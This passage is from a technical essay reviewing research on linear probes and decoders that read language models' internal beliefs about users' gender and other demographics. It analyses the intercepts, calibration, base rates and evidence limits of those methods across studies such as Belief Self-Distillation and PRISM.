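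A model's answers can also differ from its activations. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four image-reading models more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When forced to guess, the models called 72% to 97% of the babysitters male, although 93% of American babysitters are women. Yet the activations for the babysitter pictures leaned female. So if a model and a probe both default to "male", the model's answer is weak evidence that the probe is reading the activations accurately.

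To support the claim that the default is real, the author adds that Chen and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a different model, even in longer conversations. Their closest published result is that the TalkTuner readings were right more often for men than for women. That is a difference in accuracy, whereas the post's asymmetry is in where the probability starts. A probe that labels 85% of neutral messages "male" regardless of who wrote them will be right for about 85% of men and 15% of women, a gap of 70 points. The TalkTuner conversations contained more evidence than neutral messages, so their gap of about 12 points neither confirms nor rules out such a default.

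### How balanced training can still give a male default

Equal numbers of men and women in the training data rule out only one cause, an intercept that reflects a mostly male training set. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives the formula for the best intercept of a probe fitted by least squares. Inserting it into the probe's equation gives

reading = average label + w·(h − average activations),

where both averages are over the training set. With balanced classes, the average label is 0.5. A neutral message gets that reading only if its activations equal the training average, or differ from it only in ways to which the probe gives no weight. Logistic regression has a similar property. If the penalty leaves the intercept alone, the average reading over the training set equals the share of men in it, but the reading for any other kind of text can be anything.

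The difference need not be large. If the male and female clusters are as far apart as Hai and Li found in Qwen2.5-7B, a neutral message only a third of a standard deviation from the midpoint would score 0.94.

The 94% accuracy doesn't rule this out either. Chen and colleagues reported that figure for LLaMa2Chat-13B, although the author reports that the probes for the smaller model also did well in validation. On a balanced test set, a probe with 94% accuracy can label at most 56% of the users male. But that limit applies only to role-played conversations like those in the test set, and the probe could be more skewed on one-line questions about cooking.

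Probes for other properties have also ranked inputs well while scoring them too high or too low overall. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests. They ranked requests about as well on two later versions of a model as on the original, but a decision threshold chosen on one data set did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Shifting a threshold is equivalent to changing an intercept, so the same kind of error could lead a probe to classify a neutral question as male.

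The probe could also learn from the role-played conversations to associate plain writing with men. If GPT-3.5 fills the women's messages with emojis and feelings but has the men just ask their questions, the absence of those cues is evidence of a man in that data, and a well-fitted probe should use it. The probe would then classify almost any plain question as male, even with balanced classes and even if Llama-3.2-3B itself had no bias toward either gender.

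### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One could first run Garg's text-only gender classifier, trained on the same role-played conversations, on the 48 neutral messages. If it also classifies them as male, the conversations are enough to explain the default. If it scores them near 0.5 while the probe stays near 0.94, the explanation must involve the model's activations. Running the classifier on the 520 pairs would show whether the emoji effect also comes from the training conversations.

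Another test would be to train new probes on the same layer of the same model, using Neplenbroek and colleagues' templates or Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's disclosures and decoys. If the model represents unknown users as men, probes from all three data sets should give similar readings on neutral messages. If the default instead depends on how far neutral messages are from the training examples, it should change with the data set, perhaps from male to female. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* avoids scripted labels by training its readout on the model's own beliefs about users.

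It would also help to apply the gender probe on Llama to text without a user, such as a table of temperatures. If it reads the table as 0.94 male, its reading for a cooking question would be weak evidence of the user's gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues made a similar check on their main measure, which compares the activations for parts of an image with those for male and female words. On ten pictures without people, it averaged almost exactly zero. They also trained an ordinary probe on pictures in which gender was visible. It reached 97% accuracy on those pictures, but on the ambiguous ones its readings correlated at only 0.52 with the main measure. They attribute this partly to the probe extrapolating from overt cues.

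None of these tests shows whether the model treats unknown users as men. One could test this by asking it each neutral question in three versions: as it stands, with "I am a man" added, and with "I am a woman" added. If the answers to the plain question consistently resemble those for a man more than those for a woman, the model defaults to male in its behaviour. This comparison needs no probe, so its intercept and role-played training data can't affect the result. Adding any statement may change the answers, so the comparison should also include an irrelevant one, such as "I am left-handed".

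Adding neutral messages to the probe's training data, half labelled "male" and half "female", would move the probe's default towards 0.5. This would happen whether or not the model itself defaults to male, so it could correct a dashboard's readings but wouldn't show whether the model has that default.

One reader asked the author to test the probe on messages labelled with the writer's gender, to allow comparison with a base rate. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that its linear probes for concepts such as emotions and genres were systematically biased, and it used known values to largely correct their predictions with isotonic regression. With enough neutral messages from real men and women, one could correct the gender probe in the same way. A corrected reading of 0.60 could then be right for that population even if the original 0.94 came entirely from the probe.

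## Readouts trained on the model's own beliefs about users

A probe corrected with facts about real users would be accurate about those users, but it could still misreport what the model believes about them. If a chatbot mistakes a woman for a man, a perfect gender detector would output "female", but explaining the chatbot's answer requires a readout of the user model, which should output "male". The probes described so far learned from labels in a script or a template, so they could fit those labels well without reproducing the model's mistakes.

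Since 2025, researchers have also trained readouts on labels that come from the model itself. Correcting such a readout to match a base rate would make it a more accurate measure of users' attributes but a less accurate measure of the model's beliefs about them.

### Beliefs that show in the answers

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, inferred a model's beliefs about users from its behaviour. If a chatbot answers a question about renewing a driver's license by naming an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as someone who lives in Japan. They call a belief inferred this way a revealed belief.

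To measure the revealed belief, they sampled two answers to each prompt and asked another model, GPT-4.1-mini, which value of the attribute each answer assumed. The options included "none of the above", and they repeated the question with the options in ten orders (six for gender). The revealed belief is the average probability GPT-4.1-mini assigned to each value.

This average measures how consistently a model acts on an assumption, which can differ from the probability the model assigns to it. A model that gives "male" a probability of 0.6 might recommend a suit for a wedding every time, and its revealed belief would then be close to 1. If it recommended a suit in 60% of its answers, a sample of two answers would put the revealed belief near 0, 0.5 or 1. Revealed beliefs therefore reflect a model's behaviour well but give only rough estimates of its probabilities.

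The training data, SynthSys, cover 80 attributes with 3 to 20 values each. Each pair of prompts consists of a system prompt that conveys a value ("The user is a mother of 2 children") and a user prompt that contains a question whose answer depends on it. Choi and colleagues kept a pair only if the intended value had the highest probability in the revealed belief and that probability was more than 0.01 higher than with the same user prompt and an empty system prompt. They added this comparison because the models sometimes strongly favor one value without any evidence, such as "USA" for country.

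The baseline is a default reading from behaviour instead of a probe. Choi and colleagues had to compute it for the user prompts of all 80 attributes, but they report only one default, "USA". The full set of baselines would show which attributes have a strong default and how much that default depends on the question.

About 20% of the pairs passed the filter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (78,964 of 399,232) and 26% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The filter removes every pair after which the model's answers assume nothing about the user, so the training data, like the role-played conversations, include no users about whom the model has no view. The filter also treats default values oddly. If the baseline for "USA" is 0.90, an American user's prompt passes at 0.92, although the system prompt has hardly changed anything. If the baseline is above 0.99, no American example can pass.

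### A decoder that answers questions

For the readout, Choi and colleagues used LatentQA, in which a second language model, the decoder, answers questions about the first model's activations. The decoder starts as a copy of the first model. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?". The researchers replaced the decoder's activations at the question marks with activations from the first model, then fine-tuned the decoder to answer correctly. They took activations only from the user's message, because the system prompt often states the attribute outright.

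A linear probe needs labelled examples of every attribute it reads. Researchers can ask the decoder about attributes that were not in its training data, since it can already interpret words such as "married". To test its answers to such questions, Choi and colleagues held back six attributes from training: gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment and marital status.

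They compared the decoder with two simpler methods. One was a linear probe on the middle-layer activations of the last five tokens, which are part of the chat template. The other was asking the model directly, with either an open or a multiple-choice question. The test data included more SynthSys prompts and SelfDescribe, in which AI-generated users describe themselves in stereotypical terms and then ask for a Wikipedia-style infobox about themselves. A third set came from PRISM, which contains real conversations and the users' answers to a demographic survey.

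On PRISM, the decoder for the 8B model identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe that Choi and colleagues trained on users' actual genders. They conclude that the common practice of training on true attributes is a poor way to read a model's beliefs.

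Both percentages should be compared with the accuracy of giving every user the same label. If half of these users were men, answering "male" every time would be right about 50% of the time. If the model had treated 73% of them as men, the same answer would match its revealed beliefs 73% of the time, as often as the decoder did. The article does not give either share, so the 73% does not rule out a decoder that gives most users the same label.

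The result for the 70B model is weaker. Its decoder was right about gender in 47% of cases, compared with 26% and 6% for the two ways of asking directly. But always guessing the more common gender would do at least as well in a group with few non-binary people.

### The request can create the default

To get revealed beliefs for the PRISM users, Choi and colleagues needed requests whose answers would show a gender. When they asked the Llama models for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, so they rejected that request as biased. For the 8B model, they instead asked for a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary, and kept only the conversations in which both gave the same gender. For the 70B model, and for attributes other than gender, they found no requests without a heavy bias.

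Rejecting biased requests makes sense for testing a decoder, but it removes much of the evidence about defaults. If a model writes nearly every unknown user as a woman in stories but writes men into infoboxes, its default depends on the format, perhaps because most Wikipedia biographies are about men. There may then be no single number for "the model's belief about an unknown user". The agreement rule also removes conversations where the two requests gave different genders, which are probably the ones with the weakest evidence of the user's gender.

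### Reading a belief without touching it

A decoder that is itself a language model can also give a correct answer by inferring a user attribute that the model being probed never inferred. When a user mentions kimchi stew, the activations contain information about the food, and the decoder could conclude from this that the user is Korean even if the probed model had not. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, lists this as an unsolved problem for LatentQA, because it is hard to tell whether the decoder explains the information in the activations or exploits shortcuts.

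Choi and colleagues tested for this by adjusting the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a chosen answer, such as "male" for a user it had read as female, and then checking the first model's behaviour. The behaviour changed to match when the decoder read every layer, but changed much less when the decoder read only layer 15, even though that decoder's answer had changed. The two decoders had been about equally accurate, so accuracy alone does not show that a readout depends on the features that drive the first model's answers.

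They also changed the model's activations without using the decoder. They found small sets of neurons that influenced the country in the infobox (eight for South Korea, for example) and set them to extreme values while the model processed the user's message. The infobox shifted towards the new country, and so did both decoders' answers. The user's words stayed the same, so the decoders must have picked up something beyond them.

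*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, compresses each token's activations and gives the decoder only 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. With gender and age held out of the question training, the decoder matched LatentQA's accuracy once the system had trained on at least 36 million tokens of web text. Researchers can also look up the concepts behind an answer. In one example, a system prompt mentions the user's "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which suggests that the model represents "male" partly through men's names.

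The multiple-choice questions in this follow-up include "none of the above", so the decoder can abstain. But SynthSys contains only dialogues in which the model assumed something, so abstaining is never correct. Testing what the decoder does when the model assumed nothing would require the discarded dialogues.

### Neurons behind an inferred gender

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons a model uses to infer a user's gender from a stated preference. In a typical prompt, the user says they lift heavy weights at the gym, then asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for an infobox. The researchers wrote the start of the reply, ending with "gender =", and traced the model's next word, "Male", back through the network to measure how much each neuron had contributed to it.

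One neuron in layer 24 contributed an average of 5.2% when the gender was male and 1.0% otherwise, and its contribution separated the two groups perfectly. Its automatically generated description mentions gender markers. A neuron in layer 18 did almost as well for non-binary users, with an AUC of 0.999. The two neurons listed for female users had lower AUCs of 0.82 and 0.90.

Arora and colleagues note that the inferences do not occur at a fixed token position, which is a problem for any probe that reads only one token. They call their data set contrived, since the infobox forces the model to name a gender. They also traced only messages that contain a preference. Applying the same method to a neutral message could help explain a male default by showing whether "Male" comes from neurons that respond to the user's message or mostly from those that respond to the infobox.

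### Belief Self-Distillation

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (September 2026) uses the model's stated beliefs as the target instead of relying on a judge. After each conversation, Holmov, Huang and colleagues asked the model (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B or OLMo-3-7B) multiple-choice questions about 13 user attributes. Five are social and demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The others concern how the user deals with the chatbot, such as intent (benign or adversarial), emotional state and trust in AI.

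They read the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, rescaled them to sum to one, and averaged them over several versions of the question. The result is a distribution b over the values, such as 0.70 male, 0.28 female and 0.02 non-binary. There is no "unknown" option, so having no belief about the value appears only as probability spread over the answers.

The versions use different wordings, and they rotate the options because models tend to favor certain positions. The rotation does not fully balance the gender options, because with four versions and three options one gender has to come first twice, and under the published rule it is "male". A model that always chose the first option would get a belief of 0.50 male, 0.25 female and 0.25 non-binary. The versions mostly agreed, with 72% to 78% of the answers matching the most common one, averaged over the attributes. But putting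 "male" first one extra time could tip a belief that is nearly even.

The next step compresses the belief. Two frozen copies of the model take part, a teacher that reads the conversation and a student that sees only the question about the user. A matrix A turns the teacher's activations h at the last token of the conversation into a user vector with 128 entries, and a second matrix B adds this vector to the student's activations:

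v = A h,  h′ = h_student + B v.

Training adjusts only A and B, so that the student's answers b̂ match the beliefs b that the model states after reading the whole conversation. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over conversations and attributes:

KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b(value) × ln( b(value) / b̂(value) ).

The loss is zero only if the student's distribution is identical to the model's. If the model's belief is 0.70 male and 0.30 female, a student that assigns 0.50 to each has a loss of 0.08, while one that assigns 0.94 to male has a loss of 0.28. Unlike accuracy, this loss rewards the right degree of confidence as well as the right label. The student is not given the conversation, so anything it gets right about a particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

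Holmov and colleagues then trained linear probes on these vectors. The compression did not make beliefs easier to read. In Llama, the probes recovered the model's top answer with an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for probes on the full activations of 4,096 numbers. The compression did make steering more effective. Pushing Llama's user vector from one value towards another changed 78% of its answers about the user, while pushes of the same size changed 21% when they came from the full activations and 13% when their direction was random. Part of this advantage follows from the method, because training had fitted B to change answers to these same questions. The pushes were also imprecise, changing 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes.

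### Explicit cues and natural conversations

Holmov and colleagues used their belief labels to test whether probes trained on explicit cues still work in natural conversations. They wrote four phrasings for each value of each attribute, such as "I don't have much money", and placed them before 100 everyday tasks from the Alpaca data set. Like Neplenbroek and colleagues, they trained one set of probes on the activations for these prompts, with the stated value as the label. They trained two other sets with the model's top answers after natural conversations as labels, one on the full activations and one on the user vectors.

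The table shows each probe's macro-F1. The F1 score for a value such as "female" is high only if the probe finds most of the "female" cases and most of its "female" readings are right. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the values, so rare values count as much as common ones. Chance is about 0.34.

| Probe trained on | Llama, explicit | Llama, natural | Qwen, explicit | Qwen, natural | OLMo, explicit | OLMo, natural |
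|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Beliefs, full activations | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Beliefs, user vectors | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The probes trained on cues are nearly perfect on similar prompts but only a little better than chance on natural conversations. A badly placed threshold cannot explain the drop, because their AUC also falls, from 1.00 to 0.66 in Llama.

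The probe's score of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because its training data included every cue in the test. Holmov and colleagues held out 30 of the 100 tasks for testing, but none of the phrasings.

The fall to 0.43 could have more than one cause, because both the text and the label change. The label is what the user stated in the explicit prompts, but the model's top answer about the user in the natural conversations. A cue-trained probe that correctly identified a woman whom the model took for a man would therefore be marked wrong. The test shows that such probes do not recover the model's stated beliefs in natural conversations. Testing whether they are equally poor at identifying the users would require conversations with known user attributes.

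The scores are also averages over all 13 attributes, most of which earlier probes did not cover. Training on "I am a woman" may transfer much better to other evidence of gender than training on "I don't really trust AI answers" does to real conversations, where signs of distrust may look very different. Scores for each attribute would show whether the failure extends to gender, age and class. Chen and colleagues' gender probes, also trained on artificial conversations, did reach 0.85 on Reddit comments.

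The probes trained on beliefs transferred better to the other kind of text, but they also lost accuracy in two of the three models. In Qwen, the probe on user vectors scored 0.68 on natural conversations and 0.52 on explicit statements. Either the probe measured the model's beliefs inaccurately on the explicit statements, or those beliefs did not fully match what users stated about themselves. Asking the model the same multiple-choice questions after the explicit statements would distinguish between these explanations.

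### The default user

Holmov and colleagues also averaged the user vectors and found that most of them point in nearly the same direction as the average. They call this average the default user. In all three models, the probes read the default user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. Only the "benign" reading has high confidence, at 0.98. The paper describes the other five readings as less confident but gives no numbers for them. It does not report a shared default for the remaining seven attributes, such as education.

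Because the confidence is low, this description may not fit most users. With six continents to choose from, "European" can be the top answer with a probability of 0.25. The combination is even less certain. If the five other values each had a probability of 0.5 and were independent, about 3% of users would have all five.

The mean cosine similarity was 0.89 to 0.92. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and is 1 if they point the same way. A vector of length 1 whose cosine similarity with the average is c has a part of length c along the average and a part of length √(1 − c²) at right angles to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to one, so the share that is specific to the user is

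1 − c² = 1 − 0.89² ≈ 0.21, or 1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15.

This matches the paper's figure of 20% for the user-specific part, which is a share of the vector's squared length. The same part's length is 39% to 46% of the vector's length.

Language model activations generally share a large common component, whatever the text, and a component that is the same for every user does not affect how the probes distinguish between users. Adding the same long vector to every user vector, and adjusting the intercepts to compensate, would leave all the readings unchanged but raise the cosine similarity towards 1. The cosine similarity therefore does not show that 80% of what a model believes about a user is a default.

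### An average is not an unknown user

The average vector comes from tens of thousands of conversations, many of which contain plenty of evidence about the user, so it is not a default reading. If 70% of the users had told the model they were men and 30% that they were women, the average would lean male even if the model's default for an unknown user were a 50% chance of each. A model whose default is male for every unknown user could produce the same average.

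For two attributes, other evidence on Llama-3.1 conflicts with the average. Choi and colleagues found that their Llama-3.1 models assume the user is in the USA when the system prompt is empty, but the average user vector reads as European. The average also reads as male, but their request for a story produced female characters almost every time, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B preferred the word "female" after neutral conversations. These studies measured different things, so the results can all be correct, but they make it hard to treat "male and European" as this model's picture of an unknown user. The average also adds little support for the 0.94 male reading that came from a single neutral question in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

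Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus probably shapes the default. They suggest that the default reflects the user a model expects in real interactions, because WildChat consists of ordinary conversations between people and a chatbot. But only about 27,000 of their 58,000 texts came from WildChat. The other 31,000 are adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, written to get around a model's safety rules. They do not report an average for WildChat alone, which would be the relevant one for ordinary users. Even that average would describe only the people who used one chatbot service, and comparing it with a base rate would require knowing who they were.

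The agreement between the three models is also weaker evidence than it seems. All three were given the same texts and questions, so a corpus with many cues for "male" would push all of them toward that answer.

### How a modest majority becomes 0.98

If more than half of the texts are adversarial, it is surprising that the average user reads as benign with a confidence of 0.98. The explanation may lie in the arithmetic of averaging. A linear probe's score for an average vector equals the average of its scores:

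w·(average v) + b = average of (w·v + b).

The probability therefore comes from the mean log-odds, not from the mean probability or the share of users labeled benign. Suppose 60% of users score +10 for "benign" and 40% score −5. The mean score is +4, which gives a probability of 0.98, even though the probe labels 40% of users adversarial.

Hai and Li's model shows how much this depends on the separation between two bell-shaped clusters, which is s standard deviations. If a share q of users belongs to the benign cluster, the average lies (q − ½) × s standard deviations from the midpoint, and a probe that weights both classes equally gives that average a log-odds of (q − ½) × s². The table converts this into probabilities.

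| Share of users in the cluster | Clusters 2 apart | Clusters 4 apart | Clusters 6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 61% | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.77 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The same 61% majority can produce a readout of 0.61 or 0.98. The high confidence for "benign" may mean only that the models separate benign from adversarial users more cleanly than men from women. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since answers to different versions of the question agreed more often about intent (92% to 95%) than about any other attribute.

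### Probabilities of a top label

Holmov and colleagues used the model's full distribution in the distillation step, but only its top answer to train the probes that decode the average. In training these probes, a conversation after which the model gives "male" a probability of 0.51 therefore counts the same as one after which it gives "male" 0.99.

If a model answers 0.51 male and 0.49 female after every neutral question, its top label is always "male", and a probe that predicts that label perfectly reads close to 1 for all these users. This reading is well calibrated as a forecast of the top label but far too confident as a measure of the model's belief, since it makes a nearly even belief look like a collapse to "male". The beliefs in the study were often graded, with an average normalized entropy between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on the model, where 0 means certainty and 1 means equal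 probabilities. For an attribute with two values, 0.76 corresponds to probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.22.

The researchers also weighted the classes equally, so the probes' intercepts do not reflect how common each label is. In Llama, 94% of the top answers about education were "university", so equal weighting raises the score for "school" by ln(0.94/0.06), about 2.75 logits, relative to a probe that keeps the actual proportions. Among vectors that the probe scores at 0.50 for "school", the model's top answer would be "university" 94% of the time. Equal weighting is sensible for predicting rare labels, but it removes the base rate of the model's own answers when the probe is used to read a default.

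At 94%, Llama's stated beliefs come close to collapsing into a single answer, even without a probe. Holmov and colleagues point out that no attribute is this lopsided in all three models. The most one-sided answers in the other two models were "low" tolerance for AI errors in Qwen (85%) and a neutral emotional state in OLMo (82%). The study does not establish how many of the users had been to university, so we can't tell whether Llama's figure is too high.

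### Reading the default directly

The existing method allows a better test. The student receives a question about the user but no conversation, so without the added vector, its answers are the model's stated beliefs about someone who has written nothing. Comparing these with its answers after adding the average vector would show how far the corpus average departs from the default. Both sets of answers would be full distributions over the values, so top labels and class weights couldn't distort them.

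The transfer experiment also included a version of each of the 100 everyday tasks with no statement about the user, such as a request for three ways people can conserve energy. Holmov and colleagues created these prompts as controls but report no readings for them. If the model's beliefs after these prompts average 0.55 male, while the probes label nearly all of them "male", the collapse is in the probes. If the beliefs are near 0.94, the collapse is in the model's answers, and the next step would be to find out what share of the people who send such requests are men.

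## Probes tested on real people's conversations and texts

Comparing a default reading with a base rate requires knowing who the users really are. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (June 2026), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, joined by Gabriele Sarti, tested probes on conversations by people who had described themselves in surveys. The probes did far worse on these than on role-played conversations or templates.

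### Two collections of real conversations

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries, and 1,396 of them chatted with the models. Participants could choose any subject in 3,113 of the conversations. In the rest, they had to discuss their values or a controversial subject, which probably reveals more about a person than asking for a recipe does.

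Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM-X* that the conversations average only 3.4 turns. For that follow-up, 530 of the participants returned two years later, and GPT-4o played each of them in a parallel experiment. The simulated users discussed different topics than the real people did and were much more similar to one another. This similarity may help explain why probes classify role-played users so easily.

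The second source was the Community Alignment Dataset, with 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. Three quarters of these conversations began with one of 560 ready-made prompts, such as a request for cafes in Pondicherry. Because someone else wrote these prompts, they contain little evidence about the people who sent them, and most of the evidence has to come from later turns.

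The share of men among the dataset's annotators also differed between the two countries, at 69% in India and 55% in the United States, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). If the English conversations have the same mix, a calibrated probe should assign a higher probability of being male to a user who seems to live in India, whatever the message is about. That probability would reflect who signed up for the work and would be wrong for the population of India.

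### Balanced and unbalanced probes

The researchers trained two linear probes for each attribute at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using the activations at the last token. They trained the unbalanced probe on all the categories in their actual proportions, and the balanced probe on equal numbers from only two categories, such as men and women or white and Black users. For age in PRISM, the two categories were people aged 18 to 24 and people over 54. Leaving out everyone in between makes the task easier.

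No participant's conversations appeared in both the training and the test data. The average Community Alignment participant contributed 22 conversations, so a probe trained and tested on the same people could score well by recognising individuals.

Gemma's unbalanced probes on Community Alignment mostly had a macro-F1 below 0.3, although in later layers they beat both random guessing and always choosing the majority class for most attributes. Across both models and both datasets, the best unbalanced probes reached about 0.4 and the best balanced ones about 0.7. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

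The majority baseline is easy to beat on this measure. A probe that labeled every PRISM participant "male" would have an F1 of 0.67 for men and 0 for both women and non-binary people, for an average of 0.22.

A calibrated probe can still have a low macro-F1. Black participants make up 8.1% of PRISM, so a calibrated probe needs evidence worth about 2.4 logits before "Black" becomes more likely than not. If few conversations contain evidence that strong, the probe will rarely predict "Black", and its F1 for Black users will be close to zero.

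For default readings, real conversations are better training data than scripted disclosures because some real conversations reveal almost nothing about the user. From these uninformative conversations, a probe trained on PRISM without balancing the groups can learn that about two thirds of users are white. A probe trained on equal numbers of white and Black users would instead learn that half are white.

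### Kimi's stated guesses

The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger open-weight model from Moonshot AI, to guess the attributes of PRISM users. It had to choose one option per attribute and could not answer "unknown". Kimi answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, most of which were about controversial topics.

The table gives its micro-averaged F1, which equals percentage accuracy when every conversation gets exactly one label. The last column comes from the PRISM survey and counts participants, while the scores are based on conversations, so the two do not match exactly.

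| Attribute | Kimi | Always the majority | Label Kimi over-predicted | Participants with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 18–34 years old | 50.1% |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | male | 50.5% |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | native speaker | 59.1% |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | middle | 24.1% |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | never married | 58.0% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | White | 64.6% |
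| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | no affiliation | 50.8% |

Kimi beat the majority baseline only for gender and English proficiency. The researchers attribute this to over-prediction of majority classes, and six of the seven labels in the table are the most common in PRISM. Education is the exception, since 59% of participants had a university degree, which the researchers counted as "high". The prompt offered "low", "middle" and "high" without defining them, so Kimi may have used a different scale.

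A model that always chose the majority label would match the baseline exactly, so over-predicting that label can't by itself explain scores below the baseline. Kimi must have lost accuracy when it chose other labels. Kimi never guessed "55 or older", although a fifth of the participants were in that group. The confusion matrix below shows how the loss could happen, using invented counts that fit this fact and both published scores for age.

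| True age | Guessed 18–34 | Guessed 35–54 | Guessed 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 430 | 98 | 0 |
| 35–54 | 206 | 75 | 0 |
| 55+ | 140 | 51 | 0 |

A complete collapse would put all 1,000 conversations in the first column. Here 224 are in the second, and most of those are misclassified. Whatever the real counts are, the second column must contain more people aged 18 to 34 than people aged 35 to 54, because Kimi scored below the baseline.

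The guesses can still be somewhat informative. In the example, 33% of the people placed in the 35–54 group belong there, compared with 28% of everyone. A calibrated reader would have raised the probability of that group from 0.28 to 0.33 and kept "18–34" as the answer.

The "male" default is harder to defend, because PRISM has almost as many women as men. If Kimi answered "male" for 70% of an evenly divided group with 58.6% accuracy, it would have correctly identified about 79% of the men and 39% of the women. But Kimi was not told PRISM's composition, and an estimated 55% probability that a user is male would be enough for it to answer "male" for every uninformative conversation.

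### The same pattern in tweets and complete chat histories

Other models also favor the majority when they read real people's writing. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess the writers' attributes from 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 survey respondents. GPT-4o mini and Gemini refused for at least 76% of the posts, but Claude usually answered.

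Claude was right about race 79% of the time, the same as if it had always answered "White". It recognised 96% of White authors, 22% of Hispanic authors, 17% of Black authors and at most 3% of each remaining group. Pagan and colleagues find little evidence of inference beyond the base rates. That may be too harsh for race, because Claude's guesses were still informative. It mislabelled only 4% of White authors, so it must have been at least four times as likely to use the label "Black" for a Black author as for a White one.

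Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their demographics and had Llama-3.3-70B guess those demographics from the remaining messages. For gender, its weighted F1 was 0.76, against 0.52 for always answering "male". The published figures imply a smaller gap in accuracy, about 76% against 66%. Llama's gain of 10 percentage points came from histories that often ran to hundreds of messages, while Kimi gained 9 points from a few turns.

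The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and its explanations often cited questions about Linux, software engineering or finance as signs of a man. Some of these inferences could be sound in a group that is two-thirds male, but judging them would require knowing what share of the participants who asked such questions were men. Overall, the model labelled about three quarters of users "male", overstating the male majority.

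It failed to recognise any of the 59 users aged 45 or older. When guessing country, it also defaulted to the United States or the United Kingdom, which in one run made up 113 of the 124 answers naming a country outside the study. No participant lived in the United States, although that default might be reasonable for a random English-speaking ChatGPT user.

### How sparse evidence limits every probe

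When only 30% of their sentences carried a marker, Hai and Li expected an AUC of at most 0.755. That limit comes from a general formula. If a share α of texts carries evidence and the two groups' clusters are s standard deviations apart, the highest possible AUC is

AUC = α² × Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) × Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The terms cover pairs in which both texts carry evidence, only one does, or neither does. With well-separated clusters, both values of Φ are close to 1 and the formula simplifies to ½ + α(2 − α)/2. The table adds the best possible accuracy for two groups of equal size, which is (1 + α)/2.

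| Texts with evidence | Highest AUC | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.875 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.755 | 65% |
| 10% | 0.595 | 55% |
| 5% | 0.549 | 52.5% |

Subtler evidence lowers the limit further. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their template sentences into more natural prose, the separation between genders in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8. If 30% of texts contain evidence, this smaller separation reduces the limit from 0.755 to about 0.69. The limit applies to every classifier, including more complex probes, if neutral texts lie midway between the clusters, as the formula assumes.

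The formula also helps to interpret the best balanced probes on real conversations, which reached about 0.7. If each conversation reveals either the attribute completely or nothing about it, 40% of them must reveal it. Probes could also reach 0.7 if every conversation contained a faint clue, with the two groups about one standard deviation apart. A calibrated probe would give a probability of 0.5 for most conversations in the all-or-nothing case and close to 0 or 1 for the rest, but mostly moderate probabilities in the faint-clue case. A histogram of the probabilities could show which description fits better.

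Small samples can also hide a signal. When 5% of texts carry evidence, the highest possible AUC is 0.049 above chance. In a test on 100 texts, half from each group, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.058 from chance alone, so an audit would usually miss the signal. With 1,000 texts, the standard deviation falls to 0.018 and the signal becomes detectable. Hai and Li therefore recommend calling a small audit that finds no signal "underpowered" rather than concluding that the model is "unbiased".

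PRISM has enough participants in common categories, but only 31 Muslim, 21 widowed and 21 non-binary participants. Having multiple conversations from the same person does not make up for the small number of people.

### Data, probe or model

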